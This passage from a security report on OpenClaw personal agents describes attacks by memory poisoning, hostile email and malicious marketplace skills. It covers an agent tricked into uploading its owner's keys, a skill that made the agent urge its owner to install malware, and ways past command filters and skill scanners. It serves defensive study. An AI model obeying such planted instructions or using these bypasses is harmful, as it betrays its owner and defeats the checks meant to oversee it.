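| GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7 | 83.3 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Average | 24.6 | 74.4 | 64.3 | 68.3 |

Two of the attacks planted false notes, which the agent then used as intended. The agent normally checked with the owner before refunding a batch of payments. In one knowledge attack, the researchers planted a note that such refunds were routine, and when later asked for the usual refunds, the agent issued them without checking. In an identity attack, they recorded an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location. When a later message asked for a backup of the settings, the agent uploaded the owner's keys to that address.

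Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.6, but their success rate still rose from 10 per cent to between 33 and 55 per cent. The model's capability figure combines two very different results. Opus almost never followed harmful instructions written into a skill's text, but harmful code inside a skill succeeded every time because it ran without the model reading it.

The study gives limited evidence about attacks by strangers, because the researchers planted the false knowledge and identity entries with Telegram prompts that appeared to come from the owner. Agents accepted between 65 and 100 per cent of these entries, depending on the model and the kind of state, but an agent has good reason to accept a note from its owner. The knowledge results also combine two tests, since half of the cases placed the false statement in the current conversation instead of the memory file. When the researchers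 wrote the false note directly into the memory file, agents took the harmful action in 80 to 100 per cent of cases.

In July, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an email could secretly plant a false memory in an agent, in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They placed one hostile email among ordinary ones on a real mail server and let the agent process the inbox. The attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, its reply gave the user no sign of it, and the memory changed the agent's behaviour in a new session. It succeeded in 87.5 per cent of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4 per cent on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6. The attack also worked on NanoClaw and Hermes Agent.

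Zhang, Zhao and colleagues succeeded where Walsh failed on the same model, but they optimised their emails for the purpose and made smaller requests. Forwarding private mail to a stranger looks harmful, while remembering a contact's new address or a preference for a certain supplier is part of an assistant's job, and the model usually cannot check whether the information is true. Walsh reported in August 2026 that OpenClaw could save text from untrusted emails to long-term memory without the warnings attached to it, and that the agent then treated the text as trusted.

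The user is also unlikely to notice. Much of an agent's work runs on a schedule, and the user hears about it only when there is something to report. OpenClaw's memory files are readable, but few people will read them regularly as they grow over weeks.

*AutoRedClaw* reports the newest figures on poisoned files, based on 30 cases for each of three files that OpenClaw loads. With GPT-5.4, the planted text led to the attacker's action in 43 per cent of cases for the memory file, 57 per cent for the owner's profile and 60 per cent for the agent's operating instructions. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rates were 90 to 97 per cent. The study dates from October 2026, when GPT-5.4 was seven months old, so these rates may not hold for models released that autumn.

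### Risky requests at each stage

Once a hostile instruction reaches the model, the damage depends on both the framework and the model. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five Chinese products derived from it. The cases cover 13 categories of attack, including gathering information about a computer, stealing data and destroying files.

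Overall success rates ranged from 16 per cent for MiniMax's MaxClaw to 55 per cent for Tencent's QClaw. The rate was 19 per cent for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini, 30 per cent for Volcano Engine's ArkClaw, 41 per cent for Moonshot AI's KimiClaw and 50 per cent for Zhipu's AutoClaw. These products used different models, so the differences in their rates can't be attributed to the framework alone.

In one comparison, OpenClaw and KimiClaw ran on the same model, Kimi K2.5. OpenClaw carried out 50 of the 205 attacks and KimiClaw 84. Of the 12 attacks that involved spreading to other machines on a network, OpenClaw carried out one and KimiClaw eight. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to KimiClaw's looser control over tools and its greater persistence in multi-step tasks.

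They also grouped the results by stage of the agent's work. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Stage | OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw, Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in text | 30.2 | 35.9 | 47.2 |
| Login and routing | 8.1 | 16.2 | 35.1 |
| Planning | 24.0 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| Running tools | 22.6 | 22.6 | 48.8 |
| Saving state | 24.3 | 29.7 | 39.2 |
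| Returning results | 6.8 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Add-ons | 0.0 | 17.2 | 27.6 |

Each stage total adds up the successes from every attack category assigned to that stage. A category can belong to more than one stage, so a single attack can count several times. For OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini, 16 of the 18 successes under "saving state" come from the category for exploring the computer, which includes cases such as finding files that contain passwords. The row is therefore weak evidence about false memories. Most test cases also read as direct requests for something risky, so the 30 per cent figure for taking in text is not the chance that a hostile email succeeds.

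OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini carried out 26 of 43 attacks that gathered information about the computer or network, but only 14 of the other 162, and none of the 15 that tried to send data out. Information gathering looks like ordinary maintenance, and the model treated much of it that way. Searching a mailbox and replying to a client look just as ordinary in a personal agent, which may be why the request for a customer export worked at Varonis.

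The study found that KimiClaw, a relative of OpenClaw, was vulnerable to prompt injection. When a user asked it to review code, instructions in the code's comments could redirect it to a different task.

### What happens over many attempts

Walsh reports that in OpenAI's published tests, GPT-5.4 stopped 99.8 per cent of prompt injections, up from 80 per cent for the previous version. At that rate, one attack in 500 would still succeed, and an attacker can keep sending emails at almost no cost.

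If each hostile message succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to OpenAI's figure and to two rates from an attack competition that OpenClaw's documentation cites, 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

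| Success rate per message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

If one message in 500 succeeds, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 350 messages. The odds are the same whether the messages go to one person or to many people with similar agents, so an attacker who writes once to each of 1,000 people has an 86 per cent chance of succeeding against at least one of them.

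The calculation assumes that every message has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. Neither assumption is quite true of real attacks. If one message in 500 always worked on a given agent and the rest never did, sending one randomly chosen message 100 times would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding, whereas sending 100 different messages would have close to the 18 per cent chance in the table. An owner who sees repeated warnings might also disconnect the mailbox before the hundredth attempt.

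Other departures favour the attacker. OpenClaw's code is public, so anyone can set up a copy, find out which messages work and send only those. In tests with the older model GPT-4.1, *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded more often when they were adjusted to the agent's observed behaviour. Earlier messages may also change what the agent remembers, and so change the odds that later ones succeed. Because a determined attacker does not pick messages at random, the 18 and 86 per cent figures are best read as an illustration of how quickly a small risk grows.

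### Defences in the model and the flow of data

Relying on the model's trained resistance takes the owner the least effort, since they only have to choose a good model. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* recommends the newest and strongest models for any agent with tools, and cites the attack competition mentioned above, in which participants made 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios in 2026. Attacks succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 per cent against the smaller Haiku 4.5. The competition counted an attack only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rate for harmful actions alone may have been higher. OpenClaw's guidance adds that human attackers who adapt to a defence have succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against leading defences.

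Agents that resist injected instructions may also be less useful, though the evidence is thin. In the *AutoRedClaw* tests of coding agents, Claude Code followed fewer injections than Codex but completed the user's task in 36.7 per cent of cases, compared with 70.0 per cent for Codex. The two differ in model and software, so training alone may not explain the gap.

An agent that keeps learning can also become less resistant to injected instructions. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026), another October study, tested OpenClaw on tasks in email, Slack and shared files. Some agents learnt from conversations through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself. For others, a second model rewrote their skills based on past conversations. Both kinds of learning made agents more likely to carry out injected actions, such as inviting an outsider to a channel. A resistance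 score measured on a new model may therefore not hold for the agent after weeks of use.

Another measure is to mark untrusted text, which loses little usefulness because the agent can still read everything. OpenClaw surrounds the text of emails, web pages and attachments with boundary markers, labels the source as external, and tells the model to ignore instructions between the markers. It also removes character sequences that some self-hosted models use to separate speakers' turns, because an attacker could use them to make part of an email look like a system message. Walsh's failed attacks suggest that marking helps, but he tested it together with GPT-5.4, so it is unknown how much the markers contributed. The markers also don't show whether a request from "Dan" is genuine. Owners can switch marking off for Gmail and scheduled jobs, but OpenClaw advises doing so only for brief debugging.

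A detector is a separate program or model that scans incoming text and blocks suspected injections. Even one that catches 95 per cent of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade, lets one attack in 20 through. If each of those also misled the model, 14 attempts would give the attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Combining a detector with a resistant model lowers the risk, but one cannot multiply the two failure rates to calculate it, because a message that reads like ordinary business correspondence may get past both. The memory attack of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues remained effective against input filters and against defences in the model and the surrounding system. A stricter detector would also block more legitimate mail, since ordinary messages from outsiders contain instructions too, such as a client's request to move a review to Thursday.

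Owners can also write safety rules into the agent's files. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on Sonnet 4.5, the model that had done worst against planted content. One added facts to memory, such as a reminder that refunds are irreversible. Another added rules of conduct to the identity files, and a third installed a skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before acting. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded.

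| Defence | Nothing planted | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Facts in memory | 8.3 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 76.9 |
| Rules of conduct | 13.3 | 55.0 | 49.2 | 75.4 |
| Checklist before acting | 1.7 | 17.5 | 9.2 | 63.8 |

The checklist probably did best because it applied when the agent acted, whereas the facts and rules were just more text for the model to weigh against the false entries. The checklist worked only when the agent loaded it at the start of a session. All three gave little protection against harmful code in skills, which ran without going through the model.

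The same team tried telling the agent not to change its memory and identity files without the owner's approval. The share of malicious changes that got through, averaged over the four models, fell from 87 per cent to 5 per cent, but the share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100 per cent to about 6 per cent. The agent therefore learns very little by itself. The loss might be smaller in practice, since an owner could approve useful changes when asked, but frequent requests would make the owner less attentive.

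OpenClaw itself uses its source labels to keep untrusted text out of lasting memories. OpenClaw's *Provenance* explains that the framework stores each label outside the text, so the wording of a saved sentence cannot make it trusted. Once the agent has read something from the network, everything it writes later in that turn also counts as untrusted for memory. This closes a route that the file rule could close only by asking the owner. However, a tool with permission to write files can still change the memory directly. Cleaning up afterwards is also difficult, because the command for forgetting a session removes only the entries OpenClaw has tracked. Untracked paraphrases, original transcripts and external copies need separate review.

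A more thorough defence is to separate reading from acting. OpenClaw recommends giving untrusted mail to a reader agent that has no tools, or only tools that read, and passing its summary to the main agent. A hostile email can still mislead the reader agent but cannot make it send anything. OpenClaw already handles each Gmail message in a separate session, which keeps the conversations apart but leaves the agent's tools and files available. The owner therefore has to restrict the reader agent and also limit which agents may exchange messages, since OpenClaw allows all of them to by default.

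A stranger's request can still reach the main agent through the summary. If the reader agent writes that the accounts department needs the invoices at a new address, the main agent receives the request in cleaner language and perhaps without the signs that made it suspicious. The owner can limit what the reader agent passes on, for instance to a date, a time and the name of a meeting. That is enough to move the project review, but the main agent does not see the client's explanation, and any request that does not fit the format has to wait for the owner.

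CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, takes the separation further. One model receives only the owner's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as the proposed day from the email. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies rules about where it may go. In the example, the program would look up the client's proposed time, check the calendar, move the review and update the tracker. The stranger's email could not add a step that sends invoices, because the model that wrote the program never received the email.

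An attacker could still supply a false value, such as the wrong day for the review, and the design cannot verify that the client wrote the message. The design also limits what an owner can ask for. "Move the review if the client has asked" translates into fixed steps, but "deal with whatever the client needs" does not, because the steps depend on what the email says. For such requests, the owner must either approve each new step or let the email's contents affect which steps the agent takes.

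## Malicious add-ons from the skills marketplace

Defences against hostile email depend on the framework tracking which text came from outside. A skill from ClawHub also comes from outside, but OpenClaw treats its text as trusted once the owner has installed it. An attacker who publishes a skill therefore does not need to hide instructions in an email and hope the model obeys them.

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, holds the instructions. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest public versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. About 20 per cent came with files besides SKILL.md, and 10 per cent included code.

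Publishers upload a skill's folder through ClawHub's website or link to a copy hosted elsewhere. When an owner installs the skill, OpenClaw copies the folder into the agent's workspace. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, as of April 2026 it did not check a digital signature or a list of file fingerprints, either of which could have revealed tampering. It then passed the skill's text to the model unaltered.

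This design assumes that a skill's instructions reflect the owner's wishes because the owner chose the skill. But an owner who installs a skill to sort email has probably not read its instructions. OpenClaw marks a stranger's email as external, but the version that Suwansathit and colleagues studied added nothing to separate a skill publisher's instructions from the owner's.

The model may still refuse, as Claude Opus 4.6 almost always did in tests by Wang, Tu and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues reworked ten malicious skills in response to the agent's behaviour and found versions of nine that succeeded against the same model.

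### The fake Yahoo Finance skill

A skill called yahoofinance got around the command policy by having the agent pass bad advice to its owner. Suwansathit and colleagues reconstruct the skill in detail.

The publisher presented the skill as a tool for looking up share prices. In the prerequisites section of the skill's main file, the publisher claimed that it needed a separate utility, with a name much like OpenClaw's, and gave instructions for Windows and Mac users. An agent that loaded the skill would tell its owner that share prices were unavailable until the utility was installed. An owner who trusted the agent would then install it.

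The skill had no finance functions. On Windows, the owner downloaded an archive from a page the attacker controlled and ran a program. The archive's contents appear to have been encrypted, and the program that loaded them came from a separate page. On a Mac, the owner copied a command from a text-sharing site into the terminal. The command displayed a legitimate-looking web address while it decoded a second command, which fetched a script from the attacker's server and ran it.

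A scan of the skill's folder would have found no malware, because the attacker stored it elsewhere. OpenClaw's command policy did not apply because it checks commands that the model sends to a tool, and the owner had typed this one into their own terminal, outside any allowlist, approval step or sandbox.

An agent with permission to run commands might also have done the installation itself. The policy would then have applied, but by default it would not have required anyone's approval.

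Of the 470 advisories in the same study, 28 concern plugins and skills. Because the attack did not require a flaw in OpenClaw's code, that count does not indicate how many skills were malicious.

### How many skills are malicious

The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early February and judged 341 of them malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc, because they all used nearly the same trick as yahoofinance.

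Koi identified the final program in the Mac version of the attack as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents. Many of the skills were disguised as cryptocurrency tools or video summarisers, but 17 were advertised as tools for connecting the agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and other Google office services.

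Three of the remaining six skills also relied on a fake tool. Two others appeared to be working search tools for a prediction market, but an ordinary search opened a backdoor about 180 lines into the code. The last posed as a weather tool and sent out the agent's configuration file, stealing credentials without any help from the owner.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen from 11.9 per cent to under 8 per cent. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) gives a higher figure for ClawHavoc, 1,184 skills with about 247,000 installations, but that figure did not come from Tencent's own scan.

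At Cisco, Chang, Narajala and Habler tested one third-party skill, "What Would Elon Do?", on OpenClaw. Their scanner found nine problems, two of them critical and five of high severity. One was an instruction for the agent to run a command that sent data out. The researchers described the skill as "functionally malware". The test shows how directly such a skill can work, but not how common the problem is, because it covered a single example chosen for the launch of Cisco's scanner.

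Similar skills were still available after ClawHub introduced scanning. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked at the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Fadilpašić (2026) reported the findings on 25 June in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

Two of the five skills, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and installed a password stealer on Macs. They used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, with a new server and a different program. ClawHub's checks had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third skill installed Atomic Stealer.

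The other two contained no conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and made the agent recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency so that its operator could profit from the launch of a new token. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

Several studies count vulnerabilities instead of malicious skills. eSecurity Planet's *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities* describes an audit by the company ClawSecure, and Cisco cites an academic study of about 31,000 skills for various agents. The table compares the studies' figures.

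| Source | Skills examined | Result | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | Malware, backdoors or stolen credentials, checked by a researcher |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 | 824 (under 8%) | Malicious skills found as the scan continued |
| Unit 42, February to May 2026 | Not given | 5 | Malware or financial schemes that ClawHub had not blocked |
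| Koc and colleagues, 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) | ClawHub's automated verdict of "malicious" |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | 25,504 (37.8%) | ClawHub's automated verdict of "suspicious" |
| ClawSecure, in eSecurity Planet | More than 2,890 | 883 (30.6%) | At least one high or critical vulnerability |
| Academic study, in Cisco | About 31,000 | 26.1% | At least one vulnerability |

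A vulnerability in a skill may be an honest programmer's mistake, so the last two rows do not contradict Koi's lower figures. ClawHub's 0.3 per cent is lower than Koi's 11.9 per cent partly because, by the end of May, ClawHub had removed or blocked the early campaigns and the marketplace was more than twenty times larger. ClawHub's verdicts also came from a language model, and Koc and colleagues decline to treat them as an estimate of how many skills are malicious. The 206 include at least one browser tool that ClawHub blocked because it helped users evade websites' bot detection, though it may not have endangered the person installing it.

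An owner's chance of installing a malicious skill depends on which skills people choose, so none of these percentages measures it. Download counts are an unreliable measure of those choices. According to Tencent, researchers at the security company Silverfort found in March that anyone could raise a skill's download count on ClawHub without logging in. They published a test skill that posed as an Outlook integration and quietly leaked data, then pushed it to the top of the rankings. Agents that pick their own skills also favoured the most downloaded ones, according to Tencent, so a false ranking could spread a skill without any person choosing it.

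### ClawHub's checks

OpenClaw added VirusTotal scanning to ClawHub in February. VirusTotal scans files with about 70 antivirus programs and checks web addresses against records of known threats. ClawHub also searches each skill's text and code for dangerous patterns, a method called static analysis. Another check, ClawScan, uses a language model to review each skill. In April, Tencent found that these checks could stop crude attacks like ClawHavoc's.

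On 1 June OpenClaw announced that it had added NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which combines fixed rules with a language model to look for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. According to OpenClaw, when someone publishes a new version of a skill, ClawScan receives the results from VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector, along with the skill's origin and moderation history. It then gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

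ClawScan also produces a Skill Card, which records who published the skill, what it can do, where it came from and what the scan found. NVIDIA designed the card's format. ClawHub verifies these details instead of copying the publisher's description. The card helps owners who read it before installing the skill, but it does not restrict what the skill can do once installed.

Later in the year, OpenClaw added Tencent's scanner, AIG, to its reviews of skills and plugins, according to OpenClaw's blog. AIG checks for actions that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination, and for publishers who release an unusual number of skills. One account that Tencent examined had released 955 skills in three months.

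ClawHub attaches its verdict to a specific version and can withdraw that version or hold it in quarantine. If ClawHub has marked a version malicious and quarantined it, OpenClaw blocks its installation from the marketplace. The OpenClaw project acknowledges that people will still install add-ons from GitHub, private collections or files sent to them, where this block does not apply.

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared the three scanners that feed ClawScan. They were assessing their own organisations' tools, but they published the data.

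| Scanner | What it can detect | What it tends to miss | Skills flagged | Flagged among the 206 "malicious" skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware and bad web addresses | Harmful instructions, excessive permissions | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 |
| Static analysis | Dangerous code patterns, exposed passwords | The purpose of the code | 4,434 (6.6%) | 26 |
| SkillSpector | Risky instructions, mismatched descriptions | Known malware, behaviour when the skill runs | 32,856 (48.7%) | 14 |

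The last column does not measure how well each scanner detects malicious skills, because ClawScan saw the scanners' results before reaching its verdict. A VirusTotal warning may therefore have caused the verdict it appears to predict. In 50 of the 206 cases, no scanner had raised a warning, and ClawScan relied on the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history.

OpenClaw stressed in its announcement that the scanners "barely overlap". For any two scanners, the skills flagged by both were at most 10.4 per cent of the skills flagged by either, and all three agreed on only 468 skills. The low overlap is partly due to the number of skills SkillSpector flagged, which was so large that its overlap with static analysis could not have exceeded 13.5 per cent even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis did. It flagged 79 per cent of them. VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar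 numbers of skills but agreed much less, with VirusTotal flagging only 586 of the 4,434 skills that static analysis flagged.

It is still worth using several scanners because they inspect different things. VirusTotal may detect a program that steals passwords, but it cannot determine whether an email skill should forward attachments.

### Why instructions are harder to scan than code

Antivirus programs can recognise malware because copies of it share code that ordinary programs rarely contain. A harmful instruction in a skill, however, may be identical to a legitimate one. For example, many legitimate skills require another program, so a prerequisites section is not suspicious by itself. A scanner has to check whether the required program is genuine, which may mean following a link to another website.

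Whether a skill is malicious also depends on its purpose. A skill that summarises email and sends the result to Telegram moves private data to an outside service, as its owner intends, but a malicious skill could send stolen messages the same way. ClawScan rated as clean 1,196 of the 2,192 skills that SkillSpector flagged for possible data theft. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that copies meeting notes to local files using the owner's existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, although the skill's description disclosed what it did.

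A skill from a trustworthy author can still pose a security risk. ClawScan marked a skill for controlling Roku television devices as suspicious even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. The skill worked as advertised, but it could also accept commands through Telegram without clear access control, and its description did not properly disclose this.

Scans can miss harmful code that an add-on downloads later. Tencent found a supposed data recovery tool that had passed ClawHub's checks. It had professional documentation and a script of about 337 lines. The script fetched data from a remote server, decoded it and loaded it in a way that could run any program hidden inside. Data tools commonly do each of these things, but together they gave whoever ran the server control of the computer. The server was offline when Tencent investigated, so Tencent simulated the server's reply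 to show that the attack worked.

Publishers can also change a skill after people have come to trust it. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that Zenity Labs, a security research group, had found attackers copying existing skills and later adding code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million recorded downloads, though Silverfort's test is a reason not to treat downloads as a count of victims. Scanning every new version helps against this method, but it cannot detect changes to a web page that the skill tells the agent to consult.

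Running each skill in a sandbox and watching what it does would catch more of these cases. Koc and colleagues call this the most accurate approach but say it would be expensive and difficult for a whole marketplace. An attacker could also delay the harmful behaviour until after the test.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Some attackers get past the scanners with simple methods. One of the five skills Unit 42 reported hid its malware command at the start of a text file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding. Many scanners skip very large files, and VirusTotal passed the skill. JFrog, another security company, had disclosed the skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports several ways around Cisco's scanner.

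The problem extends to other marketplaces. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that began in July with imitations of popular skills for coding agents. The attackers bundled a genuine, signed program with a malicious file that the program loaded when it ran. On 26 November, AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories that still carried the malware, although 413 were copies of other repositories. The marketplace skills.sh still listed one of the skills as having passed three security audits.

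A benchmark is a better test of a scanner than individual misses, because it also includes harmless skills. In June, Tencent's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) introduced SkillTrustBench, a benchmark built with researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. The team drew 5,520 test cases from 62,652 real skills and added attacks to some of the cases. All the scanners in the comparison used the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

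Skill Vetter, a skill that checks other skills before installation, caught the most malicious cases when it ran on OpenClaw. On Hermes Agent it caught fewer but raised the fewest false alarms. Cisco's scanner detected malicious skills fairly well but wrongly flagged 24 per cent of harmless ones. SkillSpector raised few false alarms but missed the most attacks. It flags almost half of the skills on ClawHub, but ClawHub counts any serious enough advisory as a flag, which is probably a lower bar than the benchmark's.

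Tencent also tried different language models in its own scanner. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 gave the best overall results. GPT-5.5 caught many malicious skills but wrongly flagged 18.67 per cent of harmless ones. GPT-5.5 also produced 99.6 per cent of the ClawScan verdicts for ClawHub in the data from May, but ClawScan gives the model different instructions and more evidence, so its error rate could be higher or lower. Tencent makes a competing scanner and therefore has an interest in the results.

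When malicious skills are rare, even a modest rate of false alarms can make most of a scanner's warnings wrong. Suppose 30 of 10,000 skills are malicious, which is about the share in ClawHub's May verdicts, and a scanner catches all 30 but wrongly flags 24 per cent of the rest. It would produce about 2,400 false alarms, and only one warning in 80 would be correct. With the higher share of malicious skills that Koi found in early February, more than a third of the warnings would have been correct. A scanner can therefore become less useful to owners as the marketplace gets cleaner, even if its accuracy stays the same.

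Moderation also causes problems for honest authors. OpenClaw reported this spring that its team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month. About 460 of them, roughly two-thirds, were requests for a new scan from authors whose skills the system had wrongly marked suspicious. The false alarm rate can't be calculated from these figures, because the report doesn't give the total number of skills flagged that month and some authors with harmless skills will not have appealed.

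A skill can get a warning from ClawScan without doing anything wrong. According to ClawHub's *TencentCloud Image AIGC Detection* (2026), one skill appeared to work correctly, but ClawScan marked it for review in March because its listing didn't mention the passwords it needed or the steps for installing other software. Owners do need that information, but the warning looks much the same as one for a skill that might steal their files.

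By the end of May, more than a third of ClawHub's skills carried the "suspicious" label. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that "a pipeline that screams about everything teaches users to ignore it". Koc and colleagues plan to have people review some of the disputed cases, which would give the first direct measure of how often ClawScan is wrong.

Limiting who can publish skills would reduce the dependence on scanners. Trail of Bits thinks channels that control where skills come from and who can approve them could plausibly keep malicious ones out. OpenClaw is considering separate tiers for official packages and trusted publishers. NVIDIA signs its own verified skills, and the signature covers every file, so users can detect later changes. ClawHub had proposed signatures but not introduced them when Koc and colleagues wrote. A signature would not have exposed yahoofinance, because its publisher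 could have signed the false instructions.

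## Limits on commands, files and stored passwords

Once an owner has installed a malicious skill or the agent has read a hostile email, any remaining protection must come from limits on what the agent can do. OpenClaw limits commands, files, network connections and stored keys through separate mechanisms, and several of the stricter ones are off until the owner turns them on.

### From tool call to command

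Suppose the agent needs to find the latest project schedule before it moves the afternoon's review, and the model returns a tool call to run a file-search program. OpenClaw first determines where the program will run. If the owner has turned on the sandbox, the program normally runs in a container managed by Docker, a common tool for isolating programs, and can reach only the files and networks that the container's settings allow.

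OpenClaw can sandbox every session, or every session except the main one, which it uses for ordinary chats with the owner. Exempting the main session lets the agent work on the owner's files, but it weakens the protection against hostile email because owners will often ask the agent to sort their inbox in that session, where commands run directly on the computer.

Outside the sandbox, each command goes through exec approval, where a person, a rule or a second model allows or blocks it. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes as of July 2026.

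| Mode | Command on the allowlist | Any other command |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Does not run | Does not run |
| Allowlist | Runs | Does not run |
| Ask | Runs | The owner decides |
| Auto | Runs | A second model decides, or the owner if the model is unsure |
| Full | Runs | Runs |

The machine that runs the command keeps its own approvals file, and the stricter of that file and the gateway's policy applies. If a laptop's file requires a prompt for every command, the prompt will still appear even when the owner has set the gateway to "full".

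In "ask" mode, OpenClaw looks for the search program on that agent's allowlist. An entry can permit a program by name, only the copy at a particular location, or the program with certain inputs only. If no entry matches, OpenClaw prompts the owner to allow the command once, allow it always or deny it. If it can't show the prompt to anyone, it refuses the command by default.

The owner may take several minutes to answer an approval request, and the command could change in the meantime. OpenClaw therefore stores the exact command, its inputs and its working folder with the request, and refuses to run the command if any of them has changed. For a script, it also tries to record the script file, and refuses to run it if the file has changed since the approval. OpenClaw describes this protection as best-effort, because a program can load other files that the approval did not record.

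Approval controls only whether a command may start. A running command can change any file that the user's account can change, unless a sandbox prevents it. In May 2026, OpenClaw still described "full" mode without prompts ("YOLO mode") as the default outside the sandbox, so an owner who has never changed the setting has none of the checks described above.

### Why a command's text is a poor guide to its effect

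To apply the allowlist, OpenClaw has to work out from the text of a command which program will run. But the shell, the program that interprets command lines, may join, expand or replace parts of that text before running it. A list of forbidden commands will also always have gaps, because the same action can take many forms. For example, a user can delete a file with the usual utility, with a few lines of Python or by overwriting it with an empty one. A list of permitted commands has fewer gaps, but only if OpenClaw identifies each command correctly.

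Between 22 and 24 February 2026, OpenClaw fixed three flaws, including one in how its filter handled commands split across two lines. The shell joins the lines before running them, but the filter treated the line break as an ordinary character and missed a further command split across it.

Another flaw involved BusyBox and Toybox, programs that bundle many small tools, including a shell, into one file. If an owner chose "always allow" for a command that used the bundled shell, OpenClaw saved the location of the whole bundle. After that, any command could run through that shell without a prompt.

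The remaining flaw was in OpenClaw's rules for tools it considered safe. The filter blocked a risky option of a sorting tool by its full name, but many Unix tools also accept shortened option names. The filter permitted anything it did not recognise, so it allowed the shortened form.

OpenClaw's developers fixed the three bugs separately, but Suwansathit and colleagues attribute all of them to the assumption that a command's text is enough to identify it. To handle BusyBox, a program that acts as many others, the developers had to write a new module because the existing code had no way to represent such a program.

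Since the repairs, OpenClaw looks inside common wrappers. If a command starts a shell and hands it further commands, every program in those inner commands must also be on the allowlist. OpenClaw also refuses commands it cannot interpret, such as those with a suspicious line break or a shortened option that could mean several things. According to OpenClaw, it also refuses forms of PowerShell, the Windows command language, that its parser does not yet understand. Refusing these commands is more important than looking inside wrappers, because nobody can list every wrapper in advance.

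Even a perfect parser identifies only the program, and a program such as Python can do almost anything, depending on its input. An optional strict setting requires approval whenever a command contains program code, even if the owner has allowed Python. Another option automatically allows programs on connected machines if installed skills refer to them. Someone who publishes a skill can then influence the allowlist as well as the agent's instructions.

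### Approval fatigue

A filter that refuses unfamiliar commands produces more approval prompts. People who see many prompts tend to approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. OpenClaw's developers write that prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that after a few minutes users switch to YOLO mode so work can continue.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command, and some developers turned the checks off altogether. gu-log (2026), summarising an Anthropic engineering post, reports that users approved 93 per cent of prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure does not prove carelessness. But someone who has just approved a dozen harmless commands has little reason to study the next one.

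One response is to make each approval prompt easier to judge. OpenClaw can highlight the programs it finds inside a wrapped command, so that a deletion in the middle stands out. This feature is off by default and does not affect which commands need approval.

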